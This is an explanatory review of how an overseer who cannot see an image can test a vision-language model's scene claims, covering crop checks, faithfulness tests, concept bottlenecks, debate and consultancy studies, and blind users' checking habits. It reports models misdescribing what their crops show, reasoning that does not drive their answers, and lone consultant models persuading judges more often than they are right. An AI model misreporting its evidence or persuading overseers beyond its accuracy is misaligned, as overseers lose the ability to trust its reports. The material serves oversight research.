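A bounding box lets the overseer avoid this circularity, because a second model can judge the crop without seeing the rest of the room. If the first model invented the lamp, the lamp's box must contain something else, such as a patch of wall or a ceiling light. Hiding the room from the second model matters more than enlarging the object. Guo and colleagues' models could also crop, but they had already processed the whole image.

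An object still needs this check even when a detector has drawn a box around it. Grounding DINO draws a box around every object it reports, yet in the test by Li and colleagues it reported 47% of the objects that were expected in the scene but absent.

Suppose the second model accepts 80% of the crops that show a real arm with a drip and 5% of those that don't. In the earlier example, the first model wrongly lists an arm in 10% of the photographs without one. An arm that passes the check is then 31 times as probable in an operating room as in a veterinary theatre, compared with 5 times for an unchecked arm. The check rejects a fifth of the real arms, but the arms that pass regain most of their value as evidence.

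The check works less well for objects that are hard to identify alone. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, researchers replaced everything around an object with grey and asked two models to choose its name from eight options. InternVL's accuracy fell from 91% to 76%, while LLaVA's rose from 62% to 71%, apparently because the background had been distracting it.

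A surgical lamp that fills a quarter of the photograph will probably still be recognisable in a crop. If the lamp is a small, blurred disc in the background, the second model may be unable to tell whether it is a lamp, a mirror or a clock. That would show only that the crop alone isn't enough to identify the object, not that the first model invented it. The overseer could ask for a wider crop, but each addition restores some of the scene that the crop was meant to exclude. With enough of the room in view, the second model could guess that the disc is a lamp, just as the first one might have.

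A crop also can't reveal an object that the first model missed. If the model doesn't list the dog on the operating table, there is no box around the dog to check.

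## Did the model's judgement rest on the objects it listed?

A crop can confirm that a surgical lamp is in the photograph, but it can't show that the lamp influenced the model's judgement. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches the process that led to the answer, and a list of objects can be accurate without being faithful.

For a single well-supported claim, it makes little difference whether the model relied on the objects it listed, because objects the overseer has confirmed support the claim either way. The case may even be stronger if the model relied on other evidence, since its verdict is then extra evidence, provided the model has a good track record. A verdict based entirely on the listed objects adds nothing once the overseer has checked them.

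Faithfulness matters more when an overseer uses lists to predict how the model will do on new images. Suppose an overseer checks 20 lists, finds them all accurate, and accepts the next 1,000 "operating room" verdicts without asking for lists. A model that relies on the equipment should seldom give that label to a room that has none, but one that relies on pale walls and bright light might give it to an empty laboratory. If all 20 photographs showed real operating rooms, the overseer could not have foreseen this error from the accurate lists.

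### Recognising a scene without recognising the object

A model can identify a scene correctly even when it misidentifies the object. In the *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* experiment with objects on grey backgrounds, the researchers also asked LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B what kind of scene each object came from and whether that scene was indoors or outdoors. The 2,392 objects came from 1,004 of Greene's photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens, living rooms, coasts, forests, mountains and skylines.

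| Question and image | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Scene, whole photograph | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Scene, one object on grey | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| Same, counting any scene that fits the object | 85.5% | 84.7% |
| Indoors or outdoors, one object on grey | 93.8% | 85.0% |
| Scene, when the model named the object correctly | 65.6% | 60.4% |
| Scene, when the model misnamed the object | 41.8% | 31.0% |

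The last two rows also refer to objects on grey. With eight kinds of scene to choose from, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Given one object, the models usually named a plausible scene but often not the right one. The figures of about 85% for plausible answers are generous, because a scene counted as plausible if even one photograph of that kind in the collection contained the object. Both models did better with outdoor scenes than with rooms. They were more likely to name the right scene when the object was highly diagnostic, frequent or large. Size mattered most for the choice between indoors and outdoors.

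The most direct evidence on whether the models relied on object names comes from the objects they misnamed. LLaVA misnamed about 700 and InternVL 570. Each of the seven wrong names they could choose came from a list of objects typical of a different scene. If the models had worked out the scene from the wrong name, they would usually have chosen the wrong scene. They chose the right one far more often than chance, so the name was not the basis for their choice. The researchers conclude that the models process information about the scene partly separately from the object's identity. It's also possible that a model took in enough of an object's colour, material and shape to associate it with a kitchen without settling on what it was.

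The researchers also checked whether each model's answers were consistent with each other. InternVL chose a scene that could contain the object it had named in 84% of trials, but LLaVA in only 62%. For the choice between indoors and outdoors, the figures were 90% and 71%. An overseer could notice a mismatch between an object and a scene, but a match doesn't show that the model inferred one from the other.

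Further evidence comes from inside the models, which divide an image into small patches and represent each patch by a long row of numbers. The researchers compared the numbers for an object's patches with and without the rest of the scene, using a similarity measure on which 1 means that the two rows point in the same direction. The average was 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL. The background therefore changes how a model represents an object, so the representation of a lamp may partly reflect the room around it. When an object's numbers changed less, the model was more likely to identify the scene from that object alone, and the object's size didn't explain this.

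In another analysis, the researchers converted the patches' numbers into scores for words and tested whether a high score for the correct scene predicted a correct answer. It did from the first layer, with an AUC of 0.67 for LLaVA and 0.63 for InternVL, rising to about 0.8 in later layers. Scores for "indoor" and "outdoor" didn't predict LLaVA's answer until the last few layers, while in InternVL their AUC rose from near chance to 0.85 late in the network. Judgements about a scene's exact category and its broad type therefore seem to form in different ways. But these are correlations, and changing the numbers to see whether the answers changed would be a stronger test.

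The study covers only two open models, which differed from each other in almost every analysis, so it is a poor basis for predicting how a third would behave. The eight categories are also easy to tell apart, since no two are as similar as an operating room and a veterinary theatre.

### Removing the listed objects, or keeping only them

A deletion test removes the listed objects from the image and has the model judge it again. An insertion test hides everything except the listed objects, as the experiment with grey backgrounds did for single objects. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes.

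| Without the listed objects | With only the listed objects | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claim changes | Claim survives | The model relied on the objects, and they were enough |
| Claim changes | Claim changes | The objects mattered, but only together with something unlisted |
| Claim survives | Claim survives | The objects were enough, but so was the rest of the image |
| Claim survives | Claim changes | The claim probably rested on something else |

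Redundancy makes these results harder to interpret. Suppose a model outputs "operating room" whenever it detects either a surgical lamp or an anaesthesia machine. If both are present, removing only one leaves the output unchanged, so an overseer who tested one object at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both would change the output, so the test should start by removing every listed object and then try smaller groups.

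A real operating room also has monitors, drapes and gas outlets that may not be on the list, and these could support the claim after the listed objects are deleted. If the model still makes the claim without the listed objects, it didn't need them for this photograph, but it may still have used them. A list that covers almost everything in the picture would pass this deletion test too easily, since the model would still make few claims with nearly the whole image removed.

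Editing an image also creates new evidence. A grey patch painted over a lamp may have the lamp's shape, which can let a model infer what was there. Large blank areas can also change the verdict simply because the model has rarely processed such pictures. This is a bigger problem for insertion tests, where most of the image is blank. The prompt in the grey-background experiment explained that the background was hidden, which probably reduced the problem without removing it.

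Researchers can make the edits less conspicuous. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes an automatic way to do this for questions about one object, such as "Is there a spoon in the image?" One program takes "spoon" from the question, another draws a box around the spoon, and a third traces its outline. The method then widens the outline by four pixels to avoid a sharp edge and blurs the area inside.

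A control edit helps to separate the effect of losing the objects from the effect of damaging the image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, used one when they made training questions unanswerable by hiding the relevant object. They applied the same edits to random areas of other copies, so that a model could not learn to treat any damaged image as unanswerable. The same precaution suits a deletion test. If f is the model's confidence in the claim, then

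effect of the objects = f(image without a random area) − f(image without the listed objects)

where both edits are of the same kind and size. For example, suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 for the whole image, 0.85 without a random area and 0.60 without the listed objects. Of the total fall of 0.35, the control attributes 0.10 to the editing and leaves 0.25 for the objects.

### Do cited places agree with the answers?

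Many newer models cite areas of the image while they reason, by writing coordinates or by cropping and enlarging. An overseer might take these citations as a record of what the model used to reach its answer. A basic check is whether the model cites the right area when it answers correctly.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran this check on 12 models with 994 questions, such as what colour of plate a particular woman is holding. Each model gave its answer and then a box for the evidence. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. The researchers then calculated

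consistency = both right / (both right + only the answer right + only the box right)

The formula leaves out questions where the answer and the box were both wrong.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct boxes | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 75.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8% | 39.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 65.2% | 40.1% | 35.4% |

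The model with the most correct answers had one of the lower consistency scores, and the smaller Qwen model was more consistent than the larger one. Wu and colleagues take the mismatches as a sign that models answer without using the right evidence. But a model could use the right part of the image and still be bad at writing its coordinates. Training on examples with boxes at each step raised the consistency of an older model, LLaVA-7B, from 10.1% to 58.1%. Its share of correct answers rose only from 70.0% to 74.5%, so much of what it learned may have been how to draw boxes.

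Asking for the box first didn't improve the answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B drew more correct boxes this way (72.6%) but gave fewer correct answers (52.0%). The 72B model's correct answers fell to 9.6%. It was right on only 23.3% of the yes-or-no questions, far below chance, so it probably often failed to answer in the required form.

Even if the model's judgement agreed with its list of objects, that wouldn't prove the judgement relied on the list. *Faithful Grounded Visual Reasoning via Learned Proxy-Tokens* (2026) reports that a correct chain of grounded steps led to a correct answer in 76% of cases, while flawed steps rarely did, and calls this a causal link. But an easy question makes both correct steps and a correct answer more likely, even if neither causes the other. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) points out that a model can also reach the right answer through steps that don't match the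 image, or the wrong answer through steps that do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example of the second problem. A model called Pixel Reasoner located the right evidence about equally often for perception questions (65%) and reasoning questions (64%), but it had both the right evidence and the right answer for 54% of the perception questions and only 40% of the reasoning questions.

### Do cited places cause the answers?

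To test whether a model's answer depends on the evidence it cites, researchers change that evidence and see whether the answer changes. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* with Pixel Reasoner and DeepEyes, two models that crop and enlarge parts of an image as they reason. They replaced the crops with ones from the wrong places, left the written reasoning as it was and asked for the answer again. Accuracy hardly changed. When they kept the crops and put mistakes into the written reasoning instead, accuracy fell much more.

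This suggests that the crops mattered less than the text, but the test can't show that they never mattered. If the model has already written "the jacket in the crop is red", the text preserves what the model learned from the crop, so swapping the crop afterwards comes too late. Later studies avoid this by making the change while the model is still reasoning.

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced each crop as soon as a model requested it with one of the same shape from a random part of the same image. They chose random crops over blank or noisy ones because random crops look ordinary and so are less likely to disrupt the model merely by being strange. The table gives accuracy on V*, a test of finding small details in large photographs.

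| Model | No crops | Own crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

DeepEyes did just as well with random crops as with its own. The last three models clearly responded to the crops' contents, but their losses overstate how much they needed the crops. Mini-o3 was right 82.3% of the time without crops, and its own crops added only 5.5 points. When it received the wrong crops, it often detected the mismatch and requested more, reaching the limit on requests in 84.8% of runs. Accuracy was still well below normal when the researchers forced models to answer at the limit. Wrong crops can therefore greatly reduce a model's accuracy even if the right crops add little.

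Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of individual crops. Just before and after a crop, they calculated the gap between the probability the model gave to the correct option and the probability it gave to the strongest wrong option. They then compared the gap after the real crop with the gap after a random one:

visual evidence gain = gap after the real crop − gap after a random crop

For DeepEyes, most of the increase in the gap came from cropping itself. A real crop widened the gap by 0.41 on average and a random crop widened it by 0.36, so the content of the crop accounted for only 0.05. The 0.41 alone would overstate how much the model relied on that content.

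For Qwen3-VL-8B, the explanation was often that the crop was redundant. In 64% of cases, the gap was already above 0.95 before the crop, which then added almost nothing. When the gap was smaller, the crop increased it by 0.55 on average. The model therefore relied on its crops when its initial confidence was lower, but it also produced them when they made little difference. An overseer who reads only the finished reasoning would see a crop and an answer in both cases.

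Models can also misreport what a crop contains. Zhao and colleagues replaced the first crop on V* with one that either showed the object in question or didn't, then checked whether the model's next step described the new crop correctly. The models they tested included CodeV and their own model, FaithTwI.

| Model | Reported an object the crop didn't show | Missed an object the crop showed |
|---|---|---|
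| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

CodeV's result is surprising because its developers had rewarded it for cropping the right place. *CodeV* (2025) measures faithful tool use by whether the crop contains the object and whether the final answer is correct. A model can meet both criteria even if it writes in its reasoning that the object is absent.

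Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to training questions that a model can answer without cropping. When they repeated DeepEyes' training, its accuracy on V* without crops rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Over the same period, the model went from reporting the object in 51.7% of crops that didn't contain it to reporting it in 100% of them. The training didn't penalise this, because the answers were increasingly right. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a compatible result for two other models, where most of the improvement from training with a crop tool also appeared when the models answered without it.

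For FaithTwI, Zhao and colleagues selected questions that the current version of the model answered more accurately when given the correct crop. They also rewarded correct answers without a crop when the model could reliably answer without one. The final model correctly reported whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time. Without the selection and the extra reward, it was still correct 91.9% of the time, but without an initial set of 1,000 worked examples, this fell to 51.9%. The worked examples seem to have improved accurate reporting more than the selection did. FaithTwI did less well with crops it had chosen itself, wrongly reporting that the object was present in 18.2% of those that missed it.

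Coordinates may matter even less than crops. In *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) replaced each coordinate with a random one as soon as a model wrote it, so that all the later reasoning followed from the wrong place. For four open models, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on two spatial reasoning tests and on V*, but two of the models lost about three points on a counting test.

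The researchers then trained their own models with and without coordinates in the reasoning. Coordinates improved counting but did not significantly improve spatial reasoning or perception. Yan and colleagues argue that coordinates help when words can't single out an object, such as one of 40 identical bricks. When they labelled the objects in such tasks, most of the advantage disappeared. A surgical lamp is easy to single out in words, so a model probably has little use for its coordinates when naming the room. An overseer still needs the coordinates to make a crop.

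Some evidence favours citations. In *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026), models chose an area of the image and then answered using a crop of it. They were right 48.6% of the time when the area closely matched the correct one and 38.6% when it hardly overlapped, compared with 39.0% when they were given the full image. This fits the idea that good crops help, though models may also choose better areas for easier questions.

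Nearly all of these experiments concern small details in large or crowded images, where a crop should be most useful. Evidence for a claim about a whole scene is usually spread across the image, so removing or replacing one cited object should matter even less. The results also come from open models. Wang and colleagues note that outsiders can't replace the crops during reasoning in closed models such as OpenAI's o3, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to those models.

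### Models that must decide from named concepts

Instead of testing for reliance afterwards, researchers can build a model that has to decide from a list. A concept bottleneck model first gives an image a score for each of a fixed set of named concepts, such as "surgical lamp" or "tiled floor", and then uses only those scores to choose a category. The protest classifier that worked from named objects had much the same structure. A common version has three steps:

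z = φ(x)

c = W₁z

y = W₂c + b

Here φ is an image network that converts the image x into a row of features z. The weights W₁ turn the features into concept scores c, and the weights W₂ and constants b turn the concept scores into a score y for each category. Each concept contributes its score multiplied by its weight for that category. If "surgical lamp" has a score of 2 and a weight of 1.5 for "operating room", it adds 3 to that category's score.

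This allows a deletion test without cutting the object out of the image, which would leave a hole that could confuse the result. Someone can set the score for "surgical lamp" to zero, recalculate the totals and see whether the verdict changes.

The bottleneck can greatly reduce accuracy on scenes. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested the design on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They got their concepts by giving a language model the category names. A classifier that used the same image features without the bottleneck was right 47.33% of the time. A bottleneck model was right 33.64% of the time, or 35.44% when it also learned from that classifier's outputs.

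The bottleneck reduced accuracy less for objects than for scenes. On 100 object categories, the better bottleneck model reached 85.47% and the unrestricted classifier 91.30%. This fits the evidence that recognising scenes depends on information missing from lists of named things, although the scene task also had more categories, and a better set of concepts might narrow the gap. With a stronger image network, Tapli and colleagues raised the bottleneck model's accuracy on Places365 to 54.64%, compared with 43.68% for the earlier LF-CBM design. They don't give an unrestricted result for the stronger network on Places365, so the improvement doesn't show that the bottleneck now reduces accuracy less.

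### Leakage through the concept scores

A bottleneck model's verdict depends on its concept scores, but those scores can carry information beyond what their names suggest. Researchers call this leakage. Tapli and colleagues demonstrated it by replacing the concepts with random strings of letters, and separately with terms from Roman law. Bottleneck models using only simple weighted sums still classified more than 85% of the images in the 100 object categories correctly. An explanation from such a model might cite the Roman law term "jurisprudentes" as a reason for identifying an animal.

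A small example shows how this works. Suppose an image has two features, a and b, and the model calculates two concept scores:

"record" = a + b

"handle" = a − b

Half the sum of the scores is a, and half their difference is b. The final step can therefore recover both features and use them in any way, though neither is related to records or handles. In the general equations, W₂W₁ is itself a table of weights applied directly to z, so with enough concepts the bottleneck imposes no restriction.

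Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how quickly the restriction disappears. They considered k concept scores with completely random weights and an image network with d features. The expected squared error in reproducing an unrestricted linear classifier with weights w is at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The limit on the error shrinks steadily as the number of concepts grows. Once there are as many concepts as features, random concepts can reproduce the classifier perfectly.

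Tapli and colleagues tried to stop this by adding a non-linear step between the image features and the concept scores, so that the two tables of weights no longer reduce to one. Accuracy with irrelevant concepts then fell by about 25 points on the 100 object categories, to roughly 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so a lot of information was still getting through. The researchers say their final models need more investigation for leakage.

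### Tying concepts to boxes

Srivastava and colleagues tried to make the scores match their names by tying them to what is visible in the images. A language model proposes visible concepts for each category, and the detector Grounding DINO searches the training images for them. Concepts that the detector never finds, such as "loud music", are dropped. The detections serve as labels for training the concept scores. The training also includes crops of the detected boxes, each labelled with only the concept in the box.

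They also limited the number of concepts affecting each category to an average of five. Under this limit, their model was 59.74% accurate on ImageNet with one image network, compared with 18.04% for random concepts. But the limit doesn't always prevent leakage. On a bird species dataset, with a different network, random concepts reached 68.91%, compared with 75.79% for the grounded ones. The older LF-CBM, whose concepts had sensible names, reached 53.51%.

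Many bottleneck models use hundreds of concepts but display only the few with the largest contributions. Srivastava and colleagues took models trained on the birds and deleted all but the five largest weights for each species. This changed 49% of decisions for LF-CBM, 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV, but only 0.12% for their own model, which had learned to work with about five. The five strongest reasons for a decision may therefore be far from enough to produce it, even when all five contributed.

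Grounding has two weaknesses in this design. The detector searches each training image only for the concepts that the language model proposed for that image's true category. If "lamp" is on the list for operating rooms but not for laboratories, a lamp in a laboratory gets the label "absent". The score for "lamp" can then reflect the room's category more than the presence of a lamp. Grounding DINO also tends to report expected objects that aren't there, which would tie the labels even more closely to the category.

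The boxes are also used only during training. The finished model calculates the score for "surgical lamp" in a new photograph from features of the whole image, not from a box around a lamp. Pale walls and bright light could raise that score in a room with no lamp. Training on crops should make this less likely, but it doesn't rule it out. The verdict would depend on a lamp in a particular place only if the finished model calculated the score from the crop alone.

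Tapli and colleagues object that concepts tied to boxes can't express context or abstract relationships, and they take their own concepts from a language model instead. This limitation applies to any list of boxed objects, but it matters less for an operating room than for a coast or a protest. Adding "open view" or "confrontation" as a concept would let the model use context and relationships as evidence, but an overseer could no longer check the concept by looking at a crop of a single object.

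## How can an overseer who cannot see the image test the claim?

Deleting objects, swapping crops and resetting concept scores all require editing the image or the model. An overseer who can't edit either can still question the model that made the claim and other models that can process the image. Researchers have studied judges in a similar position since 2018, beginning with one that received only a few pixels.

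### Judges who see a few pixels

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) trained a small network, the judge, to recognise a handwritten digit from four or six of its light pixels, chosen at random. Two programs that could see the whole picture then took turns choosing which pixel to show the judge. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the dishonest program could choose misleading ones.

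| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, lie can change | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures are the share of pictures for which the honest program won. When the dishonest program had to name its false digit at the start, the honest one had to beat all nine possible lies to win. It still did much better than when the lie could change during the debate. An overseer who brings in an opponent should therefore ask it to name a rival scene before it offers any evidence.

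In most of the successful lies, the program claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, it could easily convince the judge that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the programs could reveal only light pixels. An honest program could have ruled out an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. Lists of cue objects have the same limitation because they also leave out absences.

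Irving and colleagues also designed a version for people, in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it in words. Each may reveal one pixel to a judge who can't see the photograph. If one debater says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, the other can claim it is a blade of grass, but then has to explain why there is no green above or below it. One pixel each is enough, because a debater who knows that a claim about a pixel is false can reveal that pixel. The researchers found it extremely hard to lie in this game, though they played it only informally. They point out that debate fails if debaters can lie about the evidence they reveal. For a claim about a scene, a grounded crop can take the place of the pixel.

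With a list of cue objects, the judge usually hears from one side only, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. The digit experiment didn't include it, but a later version, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, did. A single agent named what the picture showed and revealed the four of the picture's 36 cells that best supported this answer. The agent chose whatever answer would score highest with the judge, which had learned only from random cells. Across six sets of pictures, the agent's answers were 3 to 23 percentage points less accurate than answers based on random cells. Debate avoided most of this loss but never beat random cells by more than three points.

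Training the judge on evidence that agents had selected removed the advantage of debate. On the digits, a judge that also received the agent's claim was right 94.4% of the time with a single agent and 94.1% with the best form of debate. The networks and pictures were small, so these figures won't apply to photographs of rooms. But the results suggest that knowing how a model selects its evidence, or not letting it choose, can help an overseer as much as hearing an opponent.

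### Judges who read descriptions

Adhikari and Lapata used a text-only judge, which received only the descriptions and arguments of two vision-language models that disagreed. The models debated for two rounds. In the consultancy version, one model argued alone and the judge asked it questions. The table covers only disputed questions, and each row averages results over one model's disagreements with the other three.

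| Model | Alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Debate did best in every row, but the judge was still wrong after about four in ten debates. The large gains were for weak models whose opponents were usually better. An overseer who already knew that Qwen2.5-VL was the best of the four models and accepted its answers would have been right 55% of the time, only 5.5 points below debate.

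A more worrying weakness of consultancy was that three of the four models persuaded the judge much more often than they were right. In debate, a model's success rate roughly matched its accuracy.

The judge couldn't verify the descriptions. It could check whether a model's arguments agreed with its own description, but a model that invented a lamp and mentioned it in both would pass that check. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with a false description can mislead the judge. They report results for three sets of questions, covering general perception and cognition, college subjects, and visual mathematics, but give no separate results for scenes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well debate works for scene-level claims.

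An earlier Google DeepMind study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), included images but didn't hide them from the judge. It found no significant difference on the image questions between judging a debate and answering directly. The study hid information only in reading tasks, where the debaters had an article and the judge did not, and a tool verified the debaters' quotations. In those tasks, debate helped all but the weakest judge, but every judge did better still with the article itself. This is a reason to send a crop to a model that can process it before listening to arguments about what the crop shows.

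Kenton and colleagues also let a single consultant choose which answer to defend. The judges were about as likely to agree with the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that human judges make many of their errors in consultancy because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence.

The more recent paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* helps explain when an opponent is useful. It tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems that the judge could read in full. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken. The researchers reviewed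 a set of correct verdicts from one of these two pairs and found that the judge had verified the answer in 67% to 82% of them when there was no critic, but only 16% to 31% when there was one. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

An overseer who can't see the image can't check an objection without help. If an opponent reports a dog on the operating table, the overseer needs a box around the dog and another model to name what the box contains.

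### How blind people check descriptions

Blind people who use AI to describe images face this problem every day. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 users of such tools, all but one totally blind. To check the tools, these users tried them in familiar places, used touch and hearing, asked sighted people, and compared one app with another.

Each method had limits. One participant knew that a bar didn't sell some of the brands an app had named, and suspected that the app had identified one tequila correctly and added one that wasn't there beside it. This check depended on knowing the bar well. Another participant doubted an app's report of a vending machine in a school staff room because none of their previous schools had one, but a colleague confirmed that it was there. When two apps disagreed about whether an object was a clock or a hat, comparing them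 raised doubt but didn't settle what the object was.

An overseer should ask for the evidence before the interpretation. An app reported a form's deadline, written "10/01", as October 1st when the correct date was January 10th. The user would have been more likely to notice the mistake if the app had given the original characters. Similarly, an overseer learns more about what is visible from "a round white light on a jointed arm" than from "surgical lamp".

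Later interviews found similar habits. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), checking was easiest when people already knew something about the content. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) repeated questions, tried other AI tools and asked sighted people about medication. They trusted the tools less for locating things than for other tasks, and one participant trusted descriptions of big scenes. People may therefore check a claim about a whole scene less carefully than a claim about where a lamp is. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) also reports that without specific feedback, users blamed themselves when a model failed.

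Chen and colleagues tested whether comparing image descriptions helps blind people notice unreliable information. The fifteen participants, some with light perception, had up to four minutes per image to report any they found. They received one description, nine descriptions from three models, or a merged version of the nine with a summary of where the descriptions agreed and disagreed.

| What participants received | Claims flagged per image | Wrong or speculative claims flagged | Claims flagged by mistake | Perceived reliability (out of 7) |
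|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| Nine descriptions | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Merged version and summary | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

The middle two columns are totals for all participants. Comparison made people more suspicious, mostly of the right things. But the increase overstates how much better they became at finding errors, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one.

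Participants with several descriptions relied on disagreement between the descriptions for about 95% of the claims they flagged. Comparing descriptions would miss any mistake that the models share, such as when all three mention a lamp that would be expected in the scene but isn't there.

### Do explanations expose errors or raise trust?

A list of cue objects is a kind of explanation, and people and models may find an explanation convincing without checking it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, hearing only the defence of an answer generally made judges more likely to accept it, correct or not. On the paper's logic puzzles, these one-sided explanations helped judges recognise right answers but also led them to accept more wrong ones.

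Style can have the same effect on people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge written debates about detective stories. Some debates included jargon, extra length or flawed reasoning to favour one side. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that shifted at least one AI judge, so the effect of ordinary arguments may be smaller.

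One of Chen and colleagues' participants was also misled by tone: she considered a description very reliable because it contained no hedging, but it was among those with the most factual errors. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that blind and low-vision people who believed a recognition tool was right were almost as certain about its wrong answers as its right ones.

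*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews ways of making users question AI answers and finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. More specific cues about where AI tends to fail look promising, though the evidence is limited. An overseer would probably find "models often report expected equipment that is absent" a more useful warning than "AI can make mistakes".

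A list of objects should help an overseer catch errors if the overseer uses it to run checks that the list could fail, such as having another model examine a crop of the image. An overseer who only reads the list and finds it plausible has mainly learned that the model can write a plausible list.

### Seven tests

The tests below start with individual objects and move towards the whole scene. Several are proposals that combine findings from different experiments, so it is uncertain how useful they are for claims about a whole scene.

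#### 1. Have a second model name each crop

The second model should receive each crop alone in a new conversation, without the claim. A lamp, a table and an anaesthesia machine shown together would reveal the claim almost as clearly as stating it. The question should be open, such as "Describe what is visible, then name it", because "Is this a surgical lamp?" suggests the answer. Adding a few crops from unrelated photographs would help show whether the model will answer that it can't identify something.

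This test catches invented and misnamed objects but not omitted ones, and it can wrongly reject objects that are hard to recognise on their own. Its use on lists of cues is still a proposal.

#### 2. Choose regions without the first model's help

The overseer can divide the image into a grid and ask a second model to describe cells picked at random. This can catch selective lists, because the first model no longer controls what the overseer learns. If the only sign of a rival scene is in one of 16 cells, checking four cells would include it 25% of the time, and checking eight would include it 50% of the time. Describing all 16 is better if cost and privacy allow, with some overlap between cells so that the grid doesn't cut objects in half.

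The second model can still fail to recognise what a cell contains, and separate cells reveal little about how the room is arranged. This test is also a proposal, with some indirect support. Random evidence did well in the later digit experiment, and *Beyond Being Accurate* describes an earlier system, ImageExplorer, which let blind people explore images by touch and made them more sceptical of AI errors than people become from reading captions.

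#### 3. Ask for the nearest rival and the cue that excludes it

The overseer can ask the first model which other kind of scene the photograph could most easily show, and which visible cue rules it out. This catches lists that are accurate but not enough to support the claim.

The model may choose an easy rival, such as a kitchen, so the overseer should add others. Asking the question also reveals what sort of cue would be convincing, which could encourage the model to invent one. The overseer should therefore require a box for any new cue and put it through the crop test. Follow-up answers may also be less reliable than initial descriptions. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that GPT-4o described images accurately but struggled with the back-and-forth requests of more complex tasks. Asking for a rival is a proposal, and no experiment here tests it directly.

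#### 4. Ask which expected objects are absent

If a model claims that an image shows an operating room but doesn't list an anaesthesia machine, the overseer should hesitate to accept the claim. The overseer can ask which usual objects are missing, then ask a second model whether each one is visible, without mentioning the claim.

This catches weak claims that a list of positive cues would hide. But a model may report an expected object that isn't there, so every "yes" needs a box around the object. A "no" has nothing to box, and the object may be outside the frame or hidden behind someone. Describing every cell in the grid can make a "no" more credible. The test is a proposal, but the lies about eights in the digit game show how badly a judge can be misled when nobody can show that something is absent.

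#### 5. Let an opponent list contrary cues

The overseer gives a second vision-language model the image and the claim, and asks for the best evidence against the claim. One critique should be enough to begin with. The second model should first name the alternative scene it argues for, then draw a box around each object it cites as evidence, so that the overseer can check these objects in the same way as the first model's.

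*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in a system for detecting scam videos. A prosecution and a defence argue about the video, and a checker verifies their citations before a judge decides. The judge can also compare the arguments with the video, which an overseer without the image can't do.

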